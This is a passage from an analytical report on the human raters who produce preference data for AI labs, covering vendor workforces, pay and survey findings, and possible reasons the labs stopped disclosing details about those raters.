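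Careless or hostile ratings lower agreement among raters. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer. Suppose honest raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did. If one rater in ten chose at random, overall agreement would fall to about 69%. If that rater instead always reversed an honest choice, it would fall to about 65%. A lab could notice the drop if it gave some items to several raters, but if it collected only one label per item, it would have to rely on other checks.

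InstructGPT's raters could ask OpenAI's researchers questions. In the newer projects, contractors ask one another for advice on Slack, often about whether an example looks AI-generated.

### Who rates answers for Google?

SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational corporations, linked Google to 15 outside data vendors. Some employ or contract workers, while others run platforms where large numbers of people pick up tasks. An investigation of one vendor therefore covers only part of Google's data workforce.

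The best-documented vendor is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. The Guardian's September 2025 article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* describes Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas. A recruiter contacted her on LinkedIn in spring 2024 about a job as a "writing analyst". She expected to write, but she rated and moderated AI output, including Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and chats. Casilli, who is quoted in the article, reposted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

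*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey, interviews and the union's confidential records. The records show that GlobalLogic hires some workers through at least seven subcontractors, so people on the same Google projects can have different employers and benefits. A technical report that mentioned only "vendors" would not reveal these differences.

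Workers on Google projects describe severe time pressure. One worker at the subcontractor Digitive checks facts all day and has five minutes for each task. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy, with almost no training and written guidance that did not cover many of the answers they saw. The 97% is a target for accuracy as judged by whoever marks the work, not a rate of agreement between raters.

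In late 2024, Google also began encouraging raters to rate the parts of specialized answers that they understood. It had told them to skip such answers if they lacked the knowledge to judge them. A reader who knows only that Google used "human preference data" cannot tell whether a chemist or a technical writer judged an answer about chemistry.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said in a video interview that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of doing their own research, because the managers wanted the work done in five minutes. OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for something similar. If Lauzon's account is right and the practice was common, Gemini's mistakes could have influenced the ratings meant to correct them. But this is one person's account, and his union is in dispute with his employer.

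Another Digitive worker had rated tasks about rating AI tasks, which suggests that some raters already check automatic graders.

### What does the survey of US data workers add?

The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

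Respondents named 28 vendors. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize employed the most of them, and one respondent in ten declined to name an employer. Of those who gave their gender, 52% were women and 39% men. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80% were white, 10% Hispanic, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. The shares of women and of white people are close to those among Anthropic's general workers in 2022. About a third of the 2025 respondents had a disability, and some said in interviews that they depended on working from home.

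The median wage was $15 an hour.

| Type of employment | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The median excludes two much higher wages, but including them would hardly change it because it is based on 137 answers. The figure for independent contractors is less reliable because it comes from only 21 people.

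Many respondents also did unpaid work. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. Someone who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours and waited another three without pay would have averaged about $13.60 an hour. Unpaid training can lower hourly pay further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a worker in Britain who also started at $15 an hour but spent 12 unpaid hours training for every 36 hours of paid work, which brought his pay down to $11.25 an hour.

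The survey gives some reason to worry about the quality of the ratings. Among respondents who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Only 14% of all respondents found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. The report's summary states that 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, but this includes people who received such tasks about once a month. For 46%, it happened at least several times a week.

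The sample has serious limits. Respondents chose to take part, and they often heard about the survey through networks of workers trying to improve their conditions. The organizers said in the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that they wanted to support efforts "to build worker power". Unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. Even a random sample of this size would have been too small for precise estimates, because a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

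The survey also mixes different jobs. Some respondents compared chatbot answers, while others moderated social media or rated search results. Kirn Gill II, who described Telus's rates of $12 to $14 an hour, compares two versions of Google's search results. The survey covers only people in the United States, and the report does not break them down by age. The survey therefore can't show the demographics of the raters for Gemini, Claude or any other model.

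It also cannot show that low pay is typical of all rating work. The $15 median and the $50 on Project Lily could both be accurate, since vendors, tasks and years differ. Specialists may not be given specialist work. One respondent with a PhD said the employer had sought experts in biology, then gave them nearly the same tasks as everyone else.

### What do outsiders know about Anthropic and Meta?

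Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin adds that Anthropic reviews conversations from users who have turned on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. OpenAI may use consumers' conversations unless they opt out. People who opt in may ask different things from other users, so Anthropic's reviewers may see less typical conversations. The confirmation is consistent with the passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's system cards, but includes no pool size, vendor or pay rate.

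Workers labeling data for Meta through Mercor reportedly earned $21 an hour until late 2025, when Mercor cut the rate to $16. It is unclear how many of them compared model answers, or whether their work was used for Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026.

Mercor has used an AI to interview job applicants. AInauten's *You Could Be Next*, a summary of a magazine feature, describes a woman called Katya who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and found that she had to give an on-camera interview to an AI named Melvin. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers graded InstructGPT candidates themselves. An AI interviewer can assess many more people, but which candidates it rates highly will depend on how its makers designed it. It is unclear from the summary which lab Katya would have worked for or what tests came next.

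### Were the Kenyan workers of 2021 and 2022 raters?

The best-known report on the people behind ChatGPT, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), described about three dozen people in Kenya who labeled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter that detects such text. The workers did not compare ChatGPT's answers to decide which was better.

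For Time magazine, Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama, the outsourcing company that employed them, began the work in November 2021 and delivered its last labels in March 2022, the month the InstructGPT paper came out. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to the filter.

OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while Sama's workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Even on Sama's figures, a lab that disclosed only what it paid its vendor would be very misleading about workers' pay.

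Three of the four workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, but Sama said the number was 70, which would allow almost eight minutes each. All four described lasting mental harm and disputed how much counseling was available. Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after OpenAI had also asked it to collect violent and sexual images.

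Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's rater pool at length, but these workers were not part of it. Even that detailed description therefore left out some of the people who helped make ChatGPT safe to release.

### Which disclosure items can outsiders fill in?

The table compares what OpenAI published about InstructGPT with what outsiders have since found out about OpenAI and Google.

| Disclosure item | InstructGPT paper, 2022 | OpenAI, from outside sources | Google, from outside sources |
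|---|---|---|---|
| Pool size | About 40 | Hundreds on Project Lily; over 10,000 on some projects | Thousands |
| Recruitment channel or vendor | Upwork and Scale AI | Mercor, for some contractors | GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, among others |
| Screening | A four-part test | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Instructions | A long excerpt | Short extracts from leaked guides | Workers' descriptions |
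| Agreement | 73% between training raters | Nothing | Nothing |
| Demographics | A survey of 19 people | Nothing | Nothing specific to Google |
| Pay | No rate | Over $50 an hour on Project Lily; $100 for PhD-level questions | $12 to $14 an hour for some search raters |
| Spread of the work | One label for most comparisons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Task of each group | Described | Described for Project Lily | Described by some workers |

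Outsiders have found out more about raters' pay than OpenAI disclosed in 2022. They have found out least about how often raters agree, their demographics and how the work is divided among them, and more interviews would not necessarily help. A contractor can describe the dashboard, the rules and the hourly rate, but usually cannot know how many other people judged the same answer or what they chose. A leaked file of ratings could show both, if it identified each rater by a number and included items that several people had judged.

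## Why did the labs stop reporting it?

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, without referring specifically to raters. Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have explained why they publish less about their raters, so most explanations are inferences. Readers can still test these explanations, because each implies which details the labs would have stopped reporting first, and when.

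| Explanation | Basis | Facts that should disappear first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 | Instructions, screening, vendors | When models become products |
| Shorter documents | Inference | All nine items together | When a card replaces a paper |
| Data vendors | Inference | Demographics, pay, screening | When vendors take over hiring |
| AI feedback and automatic checks | Labs describe the change, but not as a reason for silence | Facts about raters whom machines replaced | As the human share falls |
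| Criticism and lawsuits | Inference | Pay and countries | After bad publicity |
| Large, changing pools | Inference | Pool size and demographics | As pools grow |

In fact, pool size and demographics went first, in 2023, while screening tests and agreement figures lasted until Meta's Llama 2 report that July.

### Did preference data become too valuable to describe?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive about GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He also cited safety in an interview with The Verge that week. A second Fortune article (2023) quotes him as saying "we were wrong" about openness, given how powerful AI might become.

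Safety could justify withholding some of the instructions, since a full list of what raters must mark as harmful might help an attacker find gaps. But it does not seem to justify withholding the raters' ages.

The commercial value of the data is easier to document. Google paid Scale AI, one of the vendors used for InstructGPT, about $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay it $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report republished by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). A single annotation could cost as much as $100.

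Buying this data also takes skill. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. Buyers often have to discard much of the early data, and may spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a finished model. A rival that learned which instructions and vendors worked could save time and money.

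A theft in March 2026 suggests that labs treat such details as secrets. Hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and took about four terabytes of data from the data vendor Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the data may have included labs' labeling protocols and their criteria for selecting data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor without publicly explaining why. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

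Competition could explain the timing, since OpenAI published the GPT-4 report less than four months after it launched ChatGPT. But it doesn't explain well which facts were left out. Meta left out its raters' ages, which would have told a rival little, even though it published pass marks that a rival could copy. Meta also had less to protect than OpenAI because it was giving Llama 2 away, so its missing demographics are harder to blame on competition.

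Some facts about raters can reveal a lab's plans. If a lab suddenly hired hundreds of nurses or Korean speakers, a competitor could guess what it was working on. This applies more to the expert pools of 2026 than to the 40 generalists behind InstructGPT. Another possible reason is that companies don't decide what to disclose fact by fact. OpenAI had chosen to publish nothing about how it built its datasets, which would rule out even a harmless table. This explanation is weaker because OpenAI did make an exception in the GPT-4 report, which has a footnote on annotators' wages and protections.

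Labs may also have stopped thinking demographics mattered. If raters merely extend the designers' judgment, in Coyne's terms, whether they represent the public matters much less. A lab that saw its raters this way would keep reporting screening and agreement but drop demographics, as Meta did for Llama 2. However, Meta did not give this reason, and it would not explain why Meta reported neither screening tests nor agreement figures for Llama 3.

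### Did the labs simply switch to shorter documents?

Reviewers of research papers can ask about raters, and the conference checklist for InstructGPT included questions about them. System cards usually don't have such reviewers. Academic reporting also improved while the labs reported less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found clear progress between 2018 and 2025 in how papers on language technology described their annotators, although gaps remained on pay, training and demographics. This suggests that a general loss of interest among AI researchers doesn't explain the labs' silence.

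The difference between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports shows that a change of document cannot be the whole explanation. Descriptions of raters may also have been shrinking in research papers before GPT-4. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's method for training with AI feedback. Anthropic had previously relied on workers from Upwork and MTurk, but for this paper's evaluations it used workers from the vendor Surge AI. The paper explains the switch in one sentence. This is weak evidence, since the paper was about needing fewer human labels and its readers had less reason to ask who the workers were.

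A lab can release a card instead of a paper to keep its methods secret or just to save its researchers' time, and readers cannot tell which from the published record. Internal guidance on what staff may publish could reveal the motive, but the labs have not released any that covers raters.

### Do the data vendors have the facts?

A lab that hires through a vendor may never learn its raters' ages, wages or employers. GlobalLogic, for example, used subcontractors on Google's projects, which put a second company between Google and some of the raters. But the lab would know how many comparisons it bought and what it asked raters to do. It would also receive the ratings, so it could calculate agreement on any items that two people had judged.

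Confidentiality clauses might prevent a lab from publishing what it knows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data they buy. That could explain why the textbook finds no open model, as of 2026, whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. But a ban on releasing the data would not necessarily prevent a lab from disclosing the number of raters, and large customers can negotiate. Google says its contracts already require vendors to pay a living wage, so it could also ask them for an anonymous summary of the workforce.

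Labs were already using vendors when they published details about their raters. Scale helped OpenAI recruit raters in 2020 and 2022, but OpenAI still surveyed them and published the results. Meta used several vendors for Llama 2 and described its screening in detail.

By 2025, labs' relationships with data-labeling companies had become sensitive. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on advanced AI. Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products for its workers to label. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's competitors worried about exposing their research priorities to a rival.

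Scale denied that Meta would gain any such access. Lennon and Levinson (2025), writing for Scale in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, said the company kept each customer's data separate and that Wang, who remained on the board, would take no part in its dealings with customers. Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

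Some customers left anyway:

- Google, the largest, planned to end its main contracts and discussed moving the work to Scale's competitors. It had been adding other vendors for more than a year.
- Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back, according to the same unnamed sources.
- OpenAI gave mixed signals. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it would keep working with Scale as one of "many vendors", as Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out.

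OpenAI said it had begun to leave Scale AI before Meta's investment because it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Its departure is therefore poor evidence that it feared Meta.

The heads of competing vendors described the episode in ways that suited their businesses. Jonathan Siddharth of Turing called neutrality "essential", and Garrett Lord of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight. Brendan Foody of Mercor, which also sells recruiting technology, said many labs now wanted to employ raters directly to keep their data secure.

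If Foody was right, some labs should now know more about their raters than they did when they relied on vendors. Their release documents from late 2025 and 2026 show no sign of this, although nobody has reported how many raters the labs took on. The Scale deal also came more than two years after the GPT-4 report, so it cannot have caused the original decline in reporting. And the vendors' names probably weren't much of a secret among competitors, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all bought data from the same vendor.

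### Did machines replace the raters?

AI feedback is a plausible reason the labs stopped reporting on their human raters, because the *Constitutional AI* paper came out three months before the GPT-4 report. However, the method in that paper replaced only some human judgments.

Anthropic started with a model it had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. When asked how to break into a neighbor's wifi, this model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer according to a written principle and revise the answer. They did this four times for each prompt, each time drawing a principle from a set of 16. They then trained a new model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

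The new model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers and one of the principles, then estimated which answer was better. Under one principle, the better answer was the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded each estimate as a probability, so the reward model learned less from a pair when the feedback model was 60% sure than when it was 95% sure.

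These AI judgments covered only harmlessness. Crowdworkers' choices still determined what counted as helpful, and Anthropic combined both kinds of data to train one reward model:

| Training comparisons | Judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Crowdworkers | 135,296 | 43% |
| Harmlessness | AI model | 182,831 | 57% |

Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 further comparisons between versions of the models, and they preferred the new assistant to those that Anthropic had trained on human judgments of harm. But Anthropic had changed the workers' instructions. When two answers were equally harmless, they were now told to choose one that explained the model's objections over one that merely avoided the question. Earlier workers had no such instruction, and their choices had taught the older models to be evasive. The new rule gave the new assistant an advantage, so a reader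 who didn't know about the change could have given AI feedback too much credit.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also make an argument that could justify saying less about raters. They write that even when a lab publishes tens of thousands of human judgments, nobody can read them all and work out what the model learned to value, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. That is a good reason to publish the principles, but the list covers only the judgments it replaced. Readers still need to know who decided what was helpful and who wrote the principles. The researchers say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger group should develop future versions.

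OpenAI used a similar combination for GPT-4, whose safety training relied partly on AI-graded rules. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company says such rules are less suited to judging subjective qualities, such as how good an essay is, and recommends human feedback for those.

The growth of AI feedback and automatic checks only partly explains when the labs stopped describing their raters. AI feedback could explain why OpenAI said less about the people who judged the safety of GPT-4's answers, but not why it also stopped describing those who judged helpfulness. OpenAI's first model trained mainly with automatic checks, o1, came 18 months after GPT-4. Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, more than any of the 2022 projects, but still didn't report its raters' demographics.

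The explanation is more plausible for models released since late 2024, but it is difficult to test because labs have not published how much of their preference data still comes from people. The market for human data has grown, at least in dollar terms. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Part of the new money is for testing AI agents at other businesses, so the investment doesn't prove that labs use more raters.

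The work has also changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. A program or another model can then apply those criteria to thousands of answers. Each of these workers may therefore influence a model more than someone who made a few hundred comparisons in 2022, which is a reason to report more about them.

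### Were the labs avoiding criticism and lawsuits?

Time published its investigation of OpenAI's Kenyan workers in January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 report. If OpenAI wanted to avoid more such stories, it had an obvious reason to leave out a table of raters' nationalities, because readers would have asked what raters in the poorer countries earned. That motive explains the missing demographics better than competition does. It also fits with OpenAI offering only a vague assurance about a "market wage".

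The Time story explains the silence about pay less well. OpenAI had already declined to publish the wages of InstructGPT's raters in 2022, before the story ran. And if the company wanted to hide low pay, it should have wanted people to know about work that paid well, yet outsiders learned from leaked documents that Project Lily paid more than $50 an hour. OpenAI may have kept that rate private because publishing it would prompt questions about all the others.

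Agreement figures are also hard to connect with working conditions. A low figure might embarrass a lab, particularly if readers misinterpret it, as some did with Anthropic's 63%. But the embarrassment would be about data quality, which a competitive company might worry about whatever its raters' working conditions.

Lawsuits may give labs a newer reason for caution. By late April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over its data breach, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the company collected, monitored and shared workers' data in ways that broke privacy and labor laws. The exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. A lab's lawyers might reasonably worry that anything it published about hours, pay or supervision could be used as evidence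 in a similar case. But these suits target a vendor and came three years after the GPT-4 report, so at most they help explain why labs have stayed silent.

There is some evidence that companies now have better practices to report. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, cites studies in which practitioners had become more aware of the need for diverse annotators. Some teams had revised their pay structures or provided mental health support. A company that made such changes could improve its reputation by publishing the details. However, the review covers the whole industry, and the improvements may have happened at companies other than the frontier labs.

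The available evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI disclosed less in March 2023 because it feared criticism or because it feared competition. ChatGPT's success and the Time investigation came within two months of each other, and either could have led it to do so. Fear of criticism would better explain why OpenAI left out the raters' nationalities, and fear of competition why it left out the screening test, so both may have played a part.

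### Are the pools too large and changeable to describe?

InstructGPT's researchers could count their raters and thank them by name, but a lab that buys from many vendors would find even counting them harder. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the 凤凰网 feature. The company also claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If both numbers are right, only about 0.6% of the network works in a given week. A lab reporting its pool size would have to decide whether to count everyone eligible, everyone who did any work, or only those whose work ended up in the model.

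The pools also change quickly, so a table of demographics could be out of date before the model it described came out. The feature follows Katya, the applicant Mercor's AI had interviewed. Her first project, for a lab her supervisors called only "the client", stopped two days after she joined and was canceled within the week. Mercor soon offered her a different job, grading chatbot conversations, with training that began 45 minutes after she received the email.

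This explanation fits the order of events well, because pool size and demographics become harder to report as the pool grows. Meta could still describe its tests for Llama 2 raters, because the tests stay the same however many people take them.

But a lab could describe a large pool without a complete list by surveying a random sample of raters. A sample of 400 would give every percentage to within about five points, whether the pool had 4,000 members or 40,000, provided that most of those sampled replied. The lab could also measure agreement to within about two points by having a second person judge 2,000 items. The extra judgments would cost about $2,600 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Even at $100 each, the price of the most expensive annotations, they would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of what Google was spending on Scale.

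Privacy is a good reason not to publish raters' names. The Mercor breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and named raters could face harassment over a model's behavior. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, and it weakens further as the pool grows. One Zimbabwean in a survey of 19 people might be recognizable, especially if the same paper lists the raters' names, but a nationality that makes up 1% of a pool of 10,000 includes 100 people.

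Wan and colleagues conclude that AI companies differ so much in what they disclose mostly because some give transparency more priority than others, rather than because of pressures that affect the whole industry. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on their 2025 transparency index, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle group. The researchers suggest that the large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, the labs may not have needed a strong reason to withhold facts about their raters. Once no reviewer, customer or regulator was asking for those facts, the labs could have left them out just to avoid the small effort of collecting and checking them.
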